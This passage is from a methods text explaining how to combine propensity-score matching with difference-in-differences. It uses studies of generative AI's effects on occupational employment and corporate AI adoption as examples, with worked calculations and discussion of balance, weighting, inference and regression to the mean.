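The last expression does not depend on $d$, so trends are also parallel among occupations with the same score. This result holds for the true score and for averages over many occupations. It covers only the features in $X_i$, so two occupations with equal scores may still differ in anything the researcher left out.

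### The procedure

1. **Fix the features.** They should come from the pre-period, because generative AI may have changed later values. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer juniors, the average age in an occupation rises, and matching on age in 2025 would remove part of the effect. Matching on past employment or pay carries a separate risk, regression to the mean.

2. **Estimate the score.** The usual model is a logit, $p(X_i) = 1/(1 + e^{-(a + b'X_i)})$, which the researcher fits to all treated and candidate occupations.

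3. **Drop treated units without overlap.** A treated occupation with a score of 0.95 needs candidates near 0.95. Candidates with very low scores do no harm, because nearest-neighbour matching simply leaves them out.

4. **Match.** Nearest-neighbour matching gives each treated occupation the candidate with the closest score, or the closest few. A caliper sets the largest gap allowed, and a treated occupation with no candidate inside it drops out.

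5. **Check balance.** If the matched groups still differ, the researcher changes the logit, for example by adding a squared term, and matches again. She should do this before looking at the outcomes, or she may settle on the match that gives the answer she hoped for.

6. **Run difference-in-differences on the matched sample.** Each control occupation receives a weight equal to the number of times it serves as a match, divided by the number of matches per treated occupation.

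Researchers usually set the caliper on the logit of the score, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, because the same gap in probability represents a larger difference near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. Scores of 0.50 and 0.52 are 0.08 apart on the logit scale, while 0.97 and 0.99 are 1.12 apart. A common choice is 0.2 standard deviations of the logit. *Propensity Score Matching* (Wan, 2024) cites earlier research showing that this caliper can remove more than 90% of the bias from the measured features.

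Matching with replacement allows one control to be matched to several treated occupations, which gives closer matches but relies on fewer controls. Without replacement, each control can be used only once, so close matches run out where treated occupations outnumber controls. At a score of 0.62, there are 62 treated occupations for every 38 controls, so 24 of the 62 must get a worse match or none. *On the inconsistency of matching without replacement* (2019) shows that the resulting bias can persist in very large samples, and reports that confidence intervals do not reflect it.

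The weights in the last step can change the estimate substantially. *Post-Matching Two-Way Fixed Effects Estimation* (Liu and Vazquez-Bare, 2026) tests the method on the National Supported Work Demonstration, an American job-training programme that assigned people at random. The experimental estimate of the effect on earnings was $886. A difference-in-differences comparison with people from a general population survey gave $1,714 before matching and $930 after. Keeping the same matched people but ignoring how often each control had served as a match lowered the estimate to $418. The weighted estimate's closeness to the experimental one is encouraging for matching, but the experiment's 95% interval runs from −$70 to $1,843, so it does not rule out any of the three non-experimental estimates.

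### A worked example

Suppose there are three treated occupations and six candidates for the control group. The candidates have scores of 0.60, 0.52, 0.47, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and their employment changed by 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8%. Nearest-neighbour matching produces these pairs:

| Score, treated | Change (%) | Score, matched control | Change (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | −4 | 0.60 | 0 | −4 |
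| 0.55 | −2 | 0.52 | +1 | −3 |
| 0.48 | 0 | 0.47 | +2 | −2 |
| Average | −2 | | +1 | −3 |

The six candidates grew by 4% on average, so the unmatched estimate is −2 − 4 = −6 points. The matched estimate is −2 − 1 = −3 points. Both estimate the average effect on the same three treated occupations, but the unmatched estimate assumes that without AI they would have grown by 4%, like all the candidates, while the matched estimate assumes 1%, like the similar ones. The candidates' growth falls steadily as their scores rise, which makes 1% the more believable figure. Neither estimate measures the effect AI would have on the low-scoring occupations if it reached them.

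Dropping treated occupations changes which occupations the estimate describes. Suppose the candidate with a score of 0.60 did not exist. The treated occupation at 0.62 would then have no match within a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations, and the estimate for the other two would be −2.5 points. Without a caliper, the candidate at 0.52 could be matched twice, and the estimate for all three would be −3.3 points. If each candidate could be matched only once, the one at 0.20 would have to be used as the third match, and the estimate would be −5 points. King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, accept dropping treated units as long as the researcher states which units the estimate still covers. This limitation is serious for occupations because the unmatched ones are likely to be the most exposed.

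### What does the score mean when nobody chose exposure?

In a study of a training programme, a person with a propensity score of 0.6 had a 60% chance of enrolling. The score is harder to interpret for occupations because their exposure to generative AI did not come from enrolment. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, exposure rose by different amounts because a common advance in AI affected occupations with different task content, which O\*NET had recorded beforehand. King and Nielsen explain overlap as the requirement that any treated unit could conceivably have been a control. Copywriting does not seem to meet this requirement, because it is hard to imagine copywriting that a language model could not attempt.

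For occupations, a score of 0.6 means only that 60% of occupations with the same features are in the treated group. A different exposure cutoff would give a different score. The balancing property still holds, because it concerns proportions and does not require random assignment. But a researcher cannot argue that treatment is as good as random among occupations with equal scores. She has to argue directly that two occupations with the same pay and schooling but different tasks would have followed the same trend without generative AI.

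*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* offers such an argument, though it uses regression controls instead of matching. The controls remove the part of the change in exposure that can be predicted from the workforce's age, education, sex, race and regional make-up. The paper describes what remains as "plausibly exogenous" but notes that it may still be related to some other change that affects jobs.

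### When the score predicts exposure too well

A model that predicts treatment too accurately can leave treated occupations without comparable controls. If a researcher defines exposure by a cutoff on task ratings and then puts those ratings into the logit, the model will separate the groups perfectly. The fitted scores approach 1 for every treated occupation and 0 for every candidate control, so no control has a score close to that of any treated occupation. Including the share of work done at a computer might have nearly the same effect.

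If such a feature predicts exposure but not employment trends, it can be left out of the matching, which keeps more controls available and introduces no bias. If it predicts both, it has to stay. When including it leaves no controls, the effect cannot be estimated without an assumption about how occupations outside the observed range would have behaved. This problem is common for American occupations.

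Overlap can also be thin even when most treated cases have a match. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) found matches for 100% of treated cases in its analysis of formal training and 87.2% in its analysis of registered apprenticeships. However, 62% and 43% of the control matches, respectively, were duplicates, which indicates a shortage of suitable controls.

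One way to measure the cost of reuse is the effective number of controls. If control $j$ serves $K_j$ times, it is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j K_j\right)^2}{\sum_j K_j^2}$$

Suppose 30 treated occupations share ten controls, of which one is matched 12 times and the other nine twice each. The effective number of controls is 900/180 = 5. The most-used control makes up 40% of the control average, so a strike or a change in licensing rules in that occupation could shift the estimate noticeably.

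### Measuring balance

The standard measure of balance for a feature is the standardised mean difference:

$$d = \frac{\bar{X}_1 - \bar{X}_0}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_0^2)/2}}$$

The numerator is the difference between the treated and control means, and the denominator is a typical standard deviation within the groups. Dividing by the standard deviation puts differences in wages and ages on the same scale. Wan gives the usual rule of thumb that values between −0.1 and 0.1 are acceptable. A Love plot shows these values for all features before and after matching in one chart.

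Two groups can have the same mean but different distributions. The treated occupations might all have about 50% graduates, while half the controls have 10% and half have 90%. If growth depends nonlinearly on the share of graduates, the groups will have different trends. The variance ratio, $s_1^2/s_0^2$, detects such differences in spread. It should be close to 1, and researchers usually treat values below 0.5 or above 2 as a warning.

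The worked example calculates both measures for the propensity score itself. Before matching, the treated and control means are 0.55 and 0.34, the standardised difference is 1.32 and the variance ratio is 0.11. After matching, the control mean is 0.53 and the variance ratio is 1.14. The standardised difference falls to 0.13 if we keep the original standard deviations in the denominator, but only to 0.29 if we recalculate them from the matched sample, where the scores vary less. Keeping the original ones is better because the measure then changes only when the means do.

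Many studies instead report a t-test of whether the means differ. With $n$ occupations in each group, the t-statistic is

$$t = d\,\sqrt{n/2}$$

Matching discards observations, so an imbalance can become statistically insignificant without getting smaller. A standardised difference of 0.3, for example, gives $t = 3.0$ with 200 pairs but $t = 0.95$ with 20. A t-test is also unsuitable because it assesses whether the groups differ in the wider population, while bias depends on how much they differ in the sample.

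The names of these measures can be misleading. *Double-Robust Estimation in Difference-in-Differences with an Application to Traffic Safety Evaluation* (2019) reports that weighting reduced its largest "absolute standardized difference" from 6.34 to 0.63, and compares these figures with a threshold of 1.96. Its formula divides by the standard error, which makes the measure a t-statistic, so applying the 0.1 rule to the 0.63 would lead to the wrong conclusion. The drop still reflects a real improvement, because the formula uses the same group sizes before and after weighting.

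The 0.1 rule is hard to meet with few occupations. Even if treatment were random, $d$ would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/n}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. With 30 pairs that is 0.26, so any given feature would fail the rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 1% of the time with 1,300 pairs.

### Matching firms that adopted AI

Jonathan Rice of the Central Bank of Ireland and Giulia Maria Guerrini of the European Central Bank used a larger sample. Their 2026 paper, *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, uses a language model to classify passages from 340,361 earnings calls, in which the managers of listed companies discuss results with analysts. It counts a firm as an adopter once its calls in two consecutive quarters show it using or investing in AI. Firms choose whether to adopt, so the propensity score has its ordinary meaning here, but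 that choice also creates a selection problem.

Before matching, adopters' average log employment was 0.52 standard deviations higher than non-adopters' (0.508 in the more detailed table). If both groups had bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, the average adopter would be larger than about 70% of non-adopters. Rice and Guerrini matched each adopter with a firm that never adopted, in the same quarter and broad sector, using features from the preceding eight quarters. They obtained 1,296 pairs with a caliper of 0.25 standard deviations.

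| Feature | Difference before matching | Difference after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Log employment | +0.508 | +0.010 |
| Log revenue | +0.208 | −0.007 |
| Debt relative to assets | −0.166 | −0.092 |
| Log assets | +0.145 | −0.039 |
| Operating margin | +0.061 | +0.077 |
| EBITDA margin | +0.044 | +0.074 |

After matching, the differences in all 15 features are within the 0.1 limit, though those in profit margins grew slightly. This can happen because the score gives most weight to the features that best separate adopters from the rest. The matched sample contains fewer than half of the 2,756 adopters, so the results may not hold for the others.

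After adoption, employment in the adopting firms grew 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly than in the matched firms. The gap was 0.95 points when Rice and Guerrini used a method that allows for firms adopting at different times. Using five matched controls per adopter barely changed either figure.

Matching can change the estimate substantially. In an earlier version of the study, from March 2026, which counted a firm as an adopter from its first mention of AI use, the unmatched estimate was −0.2 points a year (standard error 0.2) and the matched estimate was −1.1. Rice and Guerrini explain that adopters had been growing faster, which hid the decline. But their outcome is already a growth rate, and their regression includes an effect for each firm, which removes any constant difference in growth. Adopters' faster growth could therefore bias the unmatched estimate only if their advantage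 changed over time. The two estimates also cover different firms, since the matched sample excludes those that adopted before 2020 and those without a close match. Comparing the matched adopters with all non-adopters would show how much of the change came from the new controls and how much from the smaller treated group.

Good balance on the features did not guarantee similar growth before adoption. In the March version, a joint test rejected equal pre-adoption trends in the matched sample (p = 0.022) but not in the unmatched one (p = 0.92). In the June version, which defines adoption more strictly, the test did not reject equal trends (p = 0.475).

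Much of the adoption in these data came before ChatGPT and involved other kinds of AI. When the June results are split by date, the estimated employment effect is −0.3 points a year (standard error 0.4) before the last quarter of 2022 and −0.7 points a year (standard error 0.3) from then on. Only the later estimate is statistically significant, but the two are not clearly different. Rice and Guerrini interpret the later decline as a sign that AI has begun to replace labour. They also acknowledge that interest rates rose and the technology sector had a downturn over the same period, and that a firm may announce AI plans while already restructuring for other reasons, which matching on accounts cannot rule out.

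### Weighting and doubly robust estimation

Nearest-neighbour matching counts each candidate a whole number of times, often zero. Weighting keeps all of them but gives more influence to those that resemble the treated group. Roth and colleagues set out the formula that Abadie derived in 2005:

$$ATT = \frac{E\left[\left(D_i - \dfrac{(1 - D_i)\,p(X_i)}{1 - p(X_i)}\right)(Y_{i2} - Y_{i1})\right]}{E[D_i]}$$

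Each control receives the weight $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is its propensity score. In the worked example, the candidate with a score of 0.60 has a weight of 1.5 and the one with a score of 0.10 has a weight of 0.11. Scaling the weights to sum to one gives a control-group growth of 1.6% and an estimate of −3.6 points.

Another approach is to model the outcome. The researcher fits a regression of employment growth on the features using only the controls, then uses it to predict how the treated occupations would have grown without treatment. In the example, a straight line fitted to the six candidates predicts average growth of 0.7%, so the estimated effect is −2.7 percentage points. This method differs from adding the features to an ordinary difference-in-differences regression, which Roth and colleagues explain can be biased if the treatment effect varies with the features.

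Sant'Anna and Zhao combined the two approaches in 2020. Their estimator takes the gap between each occupation's actual and predicted growth, then compares the average gap among the treated with the weighted average among the controls. If $w_i$ equals $p/(1-p)$ for a control and zero for a treated occupation, then

$$ATT = E\left[\left(\frac{D_i}{E[D_i]} - \frac{w_i}{E[w_i]}\right)\bigl(Y_{i2} - Y_{i1} - m(X_i)\bigr)\right]$$

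The method is "doubly robust" because it needs only one of the two models to be correct. If the model of growth is right, the controls' gaps average zero under any weights. If the propensity-score model is right, the weighting corrects the errors in the growth model. Either way, the method still depends on conditional parallel trends, so it does not protect against a missing feature.

Entropy balancing, which Hainmueller introduced in 2012, does not require a model of the score. It chooses the most nearly uniform weights that make the control group's average features equal to the treated group's. With the score as the only feature in the example, it gives −2.7. Standardised mean differences are then zero by construction, so we judge how well the method worked by the weights instead. In this case, 57% of the total weight falls on the one candidate with a score of 0.60. If the treated average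 had been 0.61, above every candidate's score, no set of weights would have balanced the groups.

| Method | Control group's growth (%) | Estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 4.0 | −6.0 |
| Nearest-neighbour matching | 1.0 | −3.0 |
| Weighting by the score | 1.6 | −3.6 |
| Regression on the score | 0.7 | −2.7 |
| Doubly robust | 0.7 | −2.7 |
| Entropy balancing | 0.7 | −2.7 |

Some methods fall between these. *Covariate balancing estimation and model selection for difference-in-differences approach* (2025) keeps a model of the propensity score but estimates it so that the features balance. It shows that balancing the features' squares and products as well as their means makes its estimator of the effect at given feature values doubly robust. Synthetic difference-in-differences uses weights that fit past outcomes.

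Roth and colleagues recommend doubly robust methods as the default, except where scores come close to 0 or 1. A control with a score of 0.98 would have a weight of 49, enough to dominate the estimate. Researchers often trim such units, but Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023) show in *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap* that trimming removes the double robustness that motivated the method. They propose a bias correction that restores it while keeping the original treated group as the target. Roth and colleagues suggest that regression may be preferable when overlap is limited. Regression avoids the extreme weights but relies on the fitted line where there are few controls.

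### King and Nielsen's objection

Matching on the score treats two occupations with the same score as an ideal pair, even if their features are very different. Suppose the logit of the score is −2 + 2 × (share of graduates) + 2 × (share working remotely). An occupation with 90% graduates and 10% remote workers then has a score of 0.5, and so does one with 10% graduates and 90% remote workers.

King and Nielsen argue against propensity-score matching because it imitates a completely randomised experiment rather than a blocked one. A completely randomised experiment assigns treatment by coin flips, while a blocked experiment first groups similar units and then randomises within each group. Blocking balances the grouping features exactly, whereas coin flips balance them only on average. Other matching methods imitate the blocked design, such as Mahalanobis matching, which measures distance across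 all the features at once.

King and Nielsen also describe a paradox. Once the groups are roughly balanced, the remaining differences in score are a poor guide to differences in features, so tightening the caliper discards pairs almost at random. The sample shrinks, chance imbalances grow, and the estimate depends more on which regression the researcher runs afterwards. Choosing among the regressions after seeing their results then introduces bias, even when each regression is unbiased on its own. King and Nielsen do not extend the objection to weighting or to other uses of the score.

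Wan argues that the paradox is not a reason for concern. Mismatches within pairs go in both directions and average out over many pairs, but King and Nielsen measure them with distances, which are never negative and so cannot cancel. They demonstrate bias by picking the largest estimate from hundreds of regressions, which would produce bias under any design. A researcher whose groups are already balanced also has no reason to keep tightening the caliper. *On the inconsistency of matching without replacement* adds that matching on the full set of features would only worsen the shortage of controls, because it distinguishes between more kinds of unit than the score does.

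Wan is right that the mismatches average out, but this is more reassuring for Rice and Guerrini's 1,296 pairs than for a study of 30 pairs. A researcher with 30 pairs has only one sample, and if its treated occupations happen to involve more remote work than the controls, her estimate will reflect that difference. She can reduce the risk by matching exactly on the one or two features most likely to affect employment trends and using the propensity score for the rest. Rice and Guerrini do something similar when they match within quarter and sector.

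### Standard errors after matching

A different draw of the data would have produced different matches, and pairs that share a control are not independent. The standard errors that regression software usually reports ignore this, and Liu and Vazquez-Bare show that they can be too large or too small. In a simulation where treatment had the same effect on every unit, the average reported standard error was 0.257 and the true one was 0.086. When the effect varied with the matching feature, the reported figure was 0.209 and the true one was 0.239, and nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect 91% of the time. Liu and Vazquez-Bare's corrected formula came within 0.001 of the true standard error in both cases. In the job-training data, it raised the standard error from $593 to $635.

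Researchers often estimate standard errors for complicated estimators with the bootstrap, which re-estimates the effect on many resampled versions of the data. Roth and colleagues warn that the standard bootstrap fails for nearest-neighbour matching with a fixed number of matches. When each control is matched only once, clustering the standard errors by matched group is sometimes enough.

Liu and Vazquez-Bare find that the estimate itself can also be biased when firms adopt at different times. A single regression on the matched sample includes comparisons between early and late adopters, which were not matched to each other. In a simulation with a true effect of 5, this produced a bias of 0.7. They recommend comparing each cohort of adopters separately with firms that never adopt.

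A different problem for studies of occupations is the small number of occupations. Payroll data may cover millions of workers, but all programmers share the same exposure and the same shocks, so adding more programmers does not add independent evidence about programming. Researchers should therefore cluster standard errors by occupation, or perhaps by the whole family of computer occupations. The usual formulas for clustered standard errors assume many treated and many control clusters.

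The choice of inference method matters a lot in the worked example, which has only three pairs. Their differences are −4, −3 and −2, with a mean of −3 and a standard error of 0.58. The large-sample formula gives a 95% interval from −4.1 to −1.9, while a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, which allows for the small number of pairs, gives −5.5 to −0.5. A permutation test calculates how often a difference this large would arise if the treated and control labels within each pair had been assigned by coin flip. Two of the eight possible assignments give an average difference of 3 points in either direction, so the p-value is 0.25. This test needs at least six pairs to produce a result that is significant at the 5% level.

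The t-interval requires roughly normal differences with equal variance, which three differences are too few to confirm. The permutation test assumes that labels were assigned at random, but task content determined exposure. For studies with few treated clusters and many controls, Roth and colleagues describe another option, which uses the control group to estimate how much occupations vary. This method requires shocks to be of similar size in both groups. Because matching discards many controls, a researcher using this method has reason to keep the unmatched ones to measure this variation, even if she leaves them out of the effect estimate.

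## Should occupations be matched on their past employment and pay?

Matching occupations on their past employment and pay can bias a difference-in-differences estimate that would otherwise be unbiased. Employment and pay are usually the outcomes under study, and they change from year to year, whereas an occupation's tasks, the education it requires and whether people can do it from home hardly change. The reason to match on past outcomes is that an occupation's employment this year is the best single predictor of its employment next year. But difference-in-differences already subtracts the earlier gap between the groups, so matching isn't needed to close it.

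### Which features are worth matching on?

Ham and Miratrix's formula for the bias without matching implies that a stable feature contributes to this bias only if the groups differ in it and its effect on the outcome changes over time. Zeldow and Hatfield (2021), in *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies*, call such a feature a confounder. They show that a feature that changes over time is also a confounder if it changes differently in the two groups.

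If all the exposed occupations can be done remotely and none of the controls can, the estimated effect of AI will include any change in how much remote-work potential adds to pay. For example, if it adds 10% in 2019 and 15% in 2023, about 5 points of the change in the pay gap will be unrelated to AI.

Remote-work potential needs a separate coefficient in each period of the regression. Adding it with a single coefficient would not help, because the occupation effect $\alpha_i$ already absorbs everything permanent about an occupation. In a simulated example by Zeldow and Hatfield, the groups still diverged after a covariate was added as an ordinary control. Letting the covariate's effect vary over time stopped the divergence, as did matching on its pre-period value.

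### Regression to the mean

Suppose weekly pay averages $1,100 in exposed occupations and $1,000 in the others, and AI has no effect on either. Within each group, a fifth of the variation in pay in any one year is temporary. Without matching, the gap is $100 both before and after AI arrives, so the estimated effect is zero, which is correct.

Now a researcher matches on pay, pairing exposed occupations at $1,100 with controls at $1,100. Those controls are $100 above their own group's average, partly for lasting reasons and partly because their pay was unusually high that year. On average, four fifths of the excess lasts, so their pay falls to $1,080 while the exposed occupations stay at $1,100. The new $20 gap makes it look as if AI raised pay by nearly 2%. Matching at a different level of pay doesn't help. At $1,050, the exposed occupations would drift up to $1,060 and the controls down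 to $1,040, again leaving a $20 gap. Where exposed occupations start below the controls, the same drift makes AI appear to have lowered pay.

This is regression to the mean, and a balance table does not reveal it because the two groups' recorded pay is identical after matching. Daw and Hatfield (2018), in *Matching and Regression to the Mean in Difference-in-Differences Analysis*, simulated a programme with no effect. When the groups differed in their earlier level but not in their trend, the unmatched estimate was unbiased, but matching on the level biased it. The bias was larger when the groups started further apart and when the outcome was less persistent. Matching on another feature that fluctuates also caused bias, so matching on pay can bias a study of employment.

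Matching on past growth has a similar weakness. Melissa Garrido, a health-services researcher, explains in a summary of this literature that an earlier trend may be partly due to chance, and that part will not continue. Daw and Hatfield found that matching added no further bias when the groups differed only in their earlier trend, but the unmatched comparison was already biased in that case.

Values from 2020 and 2021 are a poor basis for matching because so many occupations were far from their usual size. Suppose an exposed occupation employs 100,000 people throughout, while a restaurant occupation employs 125,000 in a normal year and 100,000 in 2020. Matching on 2020 employment would pair them. If the restaurant occupation has regained half of the lost jobs by October 2022 and later regains the rest, it grows 11% after that date, from 112,500 to 125,000. The comparison then gives an effect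 of −11 percentage points even though AI changed nothing. An unmatched control group would also contain restaurant occupations, but it would average them with others that were already at their usual size. The pandemic also changed employment in exposed occupations, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

### When the benefit outweighs the cost

Matching on past outcomes can also remove bias, because an occupation's past employment reflects lasting traits that nobody has measured. Ham and Miratrix work out when this benefit is larger than the cost. In the simplest version of their model, with no measured features, the untreated outcome is

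$$Y_{it}(0) = a_t + b_t\,\theta_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a fixed, unmeasured trait, such as how heavily an occupation depends on business investment. Its effect on the outcome is $b_0$ before generative AI and $b_1$ after. The term $a_t$ is common to all occupations, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is noise that averages zero and is independent across periods. Let $d$ be the treated group's average of $\theta$ minus the control group's.

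Without matching, the trait creates a gap of $b_0 d$ before and $b_1 d$ after, so

$$\text{bias without matching} = (b_1 - b_0)\,d$$

This is the term $\delta_\theta \Delta_\theta$ of their earlier formula in other symbols. With matching on the past outcome, the bias depends on how much of the difference in $\theta$ the match removes. That in turn depends on the reliability of the past outcome, the share of its variance within a group that comes from the trait rather than from noise:

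$$r = \frac{b_0^2\,\sigma_\theta^2}{b_0^2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

If $\mu_0$ is the controls' average trait, then controls with a past outcome of $y$ have an average trait of

$$E[\theta_i \mid Y_{i0} = y,\, D_i = 0] = \mu_0 + \frac{r}{b_0}\,(y - a_0 - b_0\mu_0)$$

The treated group's average past outcome is $a_0 + b_0(\mu_0 + d)$. Putting that in for $y$ gives the matched controls an average trait of $\mu_0 + rd$, which leaves a difference of $(1 - r)d$. The past outcomes are now equal, so there is no earlier gap left to subtract, and

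$$\text{bias with matching} = b_1\,d\,(1 - r)$$

Matching does at least as well as not matching when $|b_1 d(1-r)| \le |(b_1 - b_0)d|$. Dividing both sides by $|b_1 d|$ gives the rule

$$r \ge 1 - \left|1 - \frac{b_0}{b_1}\right|$$

With $d = 10$, $b_1 = 1$ and $r = 0.8$, the biases are as follows.

| Trait's effect before AI ($b_0$) | Bias without matching | Bias with matching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
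| 0.9 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 |

Matching introduces a bias of 2 if parallel trends already held ($b_0 = 1$), as in the pay example, but cuts the bias from 5 to 2 if the trait's effect doubled ($b_0 = 0.5$). To decide whether to match, a researcher therefore needs some idea of how badly parallel trends fails, which is usually what she knows least about.

Matching on a measured feature such as education already removes the part of $\theta$ associated with that feature. The rest of $\theta$ explains less of the past outcome, so reliability falls and there is usually less to gain from also matching on past employment.

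### Estimating reliability

Matching on several earlier periods helps because independent noise averages out. If the trait's effect was constant over $T$ earlier periods, the reliability of all of them together is

$$r_T = \frac{T\,r}{1 + (T-1)\,r}$$

If the reliability is 0.5 with one period of data, it rises to 0.67 with two periods and 0.75 with three. If it is 0.8 with one period, using three raises it to 0.92 and reduces the bias in the table from 2 to about 0.8.

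Ham and Miratrix suggest a rough way to estimate reliability when there are at least two earlier periods. They first remove the part of the outcome that the measured features predict. If the trait's effect stayed the same between the last two periods, any change in the remainder is noise, and the variance of that change among the controls is twice the noise variance. For example, if the change has a variance of 40 and the level has a variance of 100, the noise variance is 20 and the reliability is 80/100 = 0.8.

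They applied this to a study of 2,400 public schools in Missouri, which had estimated that losing a principal lowers pupils' mathematics scores by 0.035. Six years of past scores had a reliability of 0.937, and the ratio $b_0/b_1$ was 0.936, so the rule narrowly supported matching on them. The rule gave the same result in only 53% of their resampled datasets. Matching on measured features such as enrolment and pupils' poverty removed an estimated bias of 0.012, a third of the reported effect, and adding past scores removed a further 0.003.

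Reliability probably differs a lot between sources of occupational data. Suppose log pay has a standard deviation of 0.5 among individuals in an occupation, and lasting differences between occupations in a group have a standard deviation of 0.25. An average over 50 survey respondents then has a sampling error of 0.07, which by itself limits reliability to 0.93. With 400 respondents, the limit is 0.99. Averages from payroll records covering thousands of workers have little sampling error, but a pandemic still shifts them.

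The estimate of reliability can also be too high. It is accurate only if each year's noise is independent, but a shock to an occupation often lasts several years. If half of each year's shock carries over to the next, the change between two years reflects only half the noise, and the estimate in the example would be 0.9 instead of 0.8. For the same reason, twelve monthly figures from 2021 give much less information than twelve independent measurements.

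### Can matching and differencing share the work?

Chabé-Ferret (2017), in *Should We Combine Difference In Differences with Conditioning on Pre-Treatment Outcomes?*, shows that it is wrong to defend the combination, as researchers often do, by saying that differencing removes permanent differences while matching on past outcomes removes temporary ones. In his model, people differ in a permanent trait and also receive temporary shocks, a fraction $\rho$ of which carries over to the next period. Either the trait or the shocks can affect who enters treatment.

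| Method | When it is unbiased in large samples |
|---|---|
| Matching on the past outcome | The permanent trait does not affect entry, once we know the past outcome |
| Difference-in-differences | Temporary shocks do not affect entry, or do not persist |
| Both combined | The permanent trait does not affect entry, or temporary shocks do not persist |

Combining matching on past outcomes with difference-in-differences works only where one of the two methods would have worked alone. If the permanent trait affects entry into treatment and shocks persist, the combination fails even when plain difference-in-differences is unbiased. This is because differencing needs a constant gap between the groups, but the outcomes of the matched controls and the treated group diverge over time.

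After $h$ periods, the drift has reached a fraction $1 - \rho^h$ of its final size. With the numbers from the table ($b_0 = b_1 = 1$) and $\rho = 0.5$ a year, the false gap is 1 point after one year, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three, approaching a final size of 2. In an event study, this would look much like an effect that grows as AI improves. Matching on 2021 values and measuring changes from 2022 would leave out the first year's drift but still give a false effect of 0.75 points by 2024.

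Chabé-Ferret also compared the methods with two randomised trials of American job-training programmes. In one, difference-in-differences had a bias equal to 73% of the experimental effect when matching only on fixed characteristics such as age and schooling, and 332% when also matching on past earnings. In the other, the figures were 22% and −137%. These comparisons measured baseline earnings about as long before the programme as they measured the outcome after it, which can cancel the effect of the temporary fall in earnings that leads people to enrol. In his simulations, matching on three past outcomes did much better than matching on one, but he found no trial that had tested this. He recommends leaving out past outcomes when only a few are available, and otherwise matching on all of them.

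People enrol in training because their earnings have fallen, but a bad year did not cause occupations to become exposed to generative AI. This difference in how units come to be treated matters more than the choice of method. Garrido describes an exchange in which the health economist Andrew Ryan found that matching on past outcomes reduced bias, apparently contradicting Daw and Hatfield. Further simulations showed that the results differed because of how units came to be treated. Matching can help when units come from one population and enter treatment because of their own past outcomes, but it can do harm when the treated and control groups come from populations with different averages, which fairly describes office and manual occupations.

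Firms that adopt AI are closer to the training case, because a firm may invest after a good year or automate after a bad one. Rice and Guerrini therefore have a better reason to match on past employment and revenue than a study of occupations would. They use the preceding eight quarters, so the match depends less on any single unusual quarter.

Park and Sasaki (2026), in *Choosing A Headline Estimand from Matching, DID, and Hybrid Designs*, give another reason to combine matching with difference-in-differences. They consider a researcher who has one estimate from matching on an earlier outcome and comparing later levels, one from difference-in-differences, and one from doing both, but doesn't know which rests on the right assumption. Under certain conditions, the combined estimate lies between the other two. Suppose matching gives −6, the combination −4 and difference-in-differences −1. If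 one of these is correct, reporting −4 risks an error of at most 3, while reporting −6 or −1 risks an error of up to 5. Park and Sasaki recommend the combined estimate as the main one, with the other two as bounds.

This is a sensible way to hedge, but it is less convincing for occupations. One condition is that units with higher past outcomes would grow more slowly without treatment. If well-paid occupations would have had faster pay growth than badly paid ones even without AI, the combined estimate need not lie in the middle. The argument also starts from complete uncertainty about which assumption is right, but we know that past employment shocks did not determine which tasks a language model can do.

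The argument for matching is stronger in small samples. Ge and Ham (2025), in *Bias-Variance Tradeoff of Matching Prior to Difference-in-Differences*, extend Ham and Miratrix's model to the precision of the estimate. Matching on features can make the estimate less precise by discarding controls, but once a researcher has decided to match, adding past outcomes always makes it more precise. Ge and Ham judge the methods by mean squared error, the squared bias plus the variance. An estimate with a bias of 2 and a standard error of 2 has a typical error of $\sqrt{4+4} = 2.8$, smaller than that of an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 4. However, the biased estimate's confidence interval is centred on the wrong value.

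Stable features of occupations are a safer basis for the main estimate than past employment and pay. *Constructing a More Closely Matched Control Group in a Difference-in-Differences Analysis* (2020) also advises against matching on outcomes, and *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* compares occupations with similar workforces rather than similar employment histories. A second match on average employment over several years before 2020 would be a useful check. But it would itself make the groups' earlier employment paths more similar, so their similarity in those years could no longer count as evidence for parallel trends.

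### Is education a confounder or a channel?

Matching on a confounder, a feature that makes the exposed occupations change differently for reasons unrelated to AI, removes bias. Education could be a confounder and also a channel through which AI has its effect, and matching on a channel removes part of what the study set out to measure.

If an exposed occupation's share of graduates falls from 60% in 2021 to 54% in 2025, AI may have caused some of the fall, so researchers match on values from before generative AI arrived. But if the share would have changed anyway, ignoring that change leaves the comparison confounded. Zeldow and Hatfield conclude that it is difficult to get an unbiased estimate when the treatment, in this case AI, and other causes both change a feature of the occupations.

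*Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) offers a solution. The researcher uses the control group to predict how the feature would have changed without treatment, and adjusts for the prediction instead of the recorded value. If control occupations that also started at 60% rose to 62%, she would use 62%. This is valid under a further assumption, that without treatment the share of graduates would have changed in the same way in both groups, given the same starting point and other pre-period features.

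Using only pre-period values avoids this problem but leaves a subtler one. Suppose again that the share of graduates is 40 percentage points higher in the exposed occupations, and that after 2022 growth slowed by 5 points more in all-graduate occupations than in those with no graduates. Matching on education then removes 2 points of the exposed occupations' relative decline, changing the estimate from −6 to −4 points.

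If graduate hiring slowed because firms had over-recruited after the pandemic, −4 is the better estimate. If it slowed because AI now does some of what graduates used to do, including in occupations with low exposure scores, the matched controls have lost jobs to AI too, and −4 understates the job losses from AI. *Practice Makes Perfect* studies the second possibility for pay by testing whether the return to schooling changed in exposed occupations after ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their patterns weaken when they control for education, which we would expect in either case.

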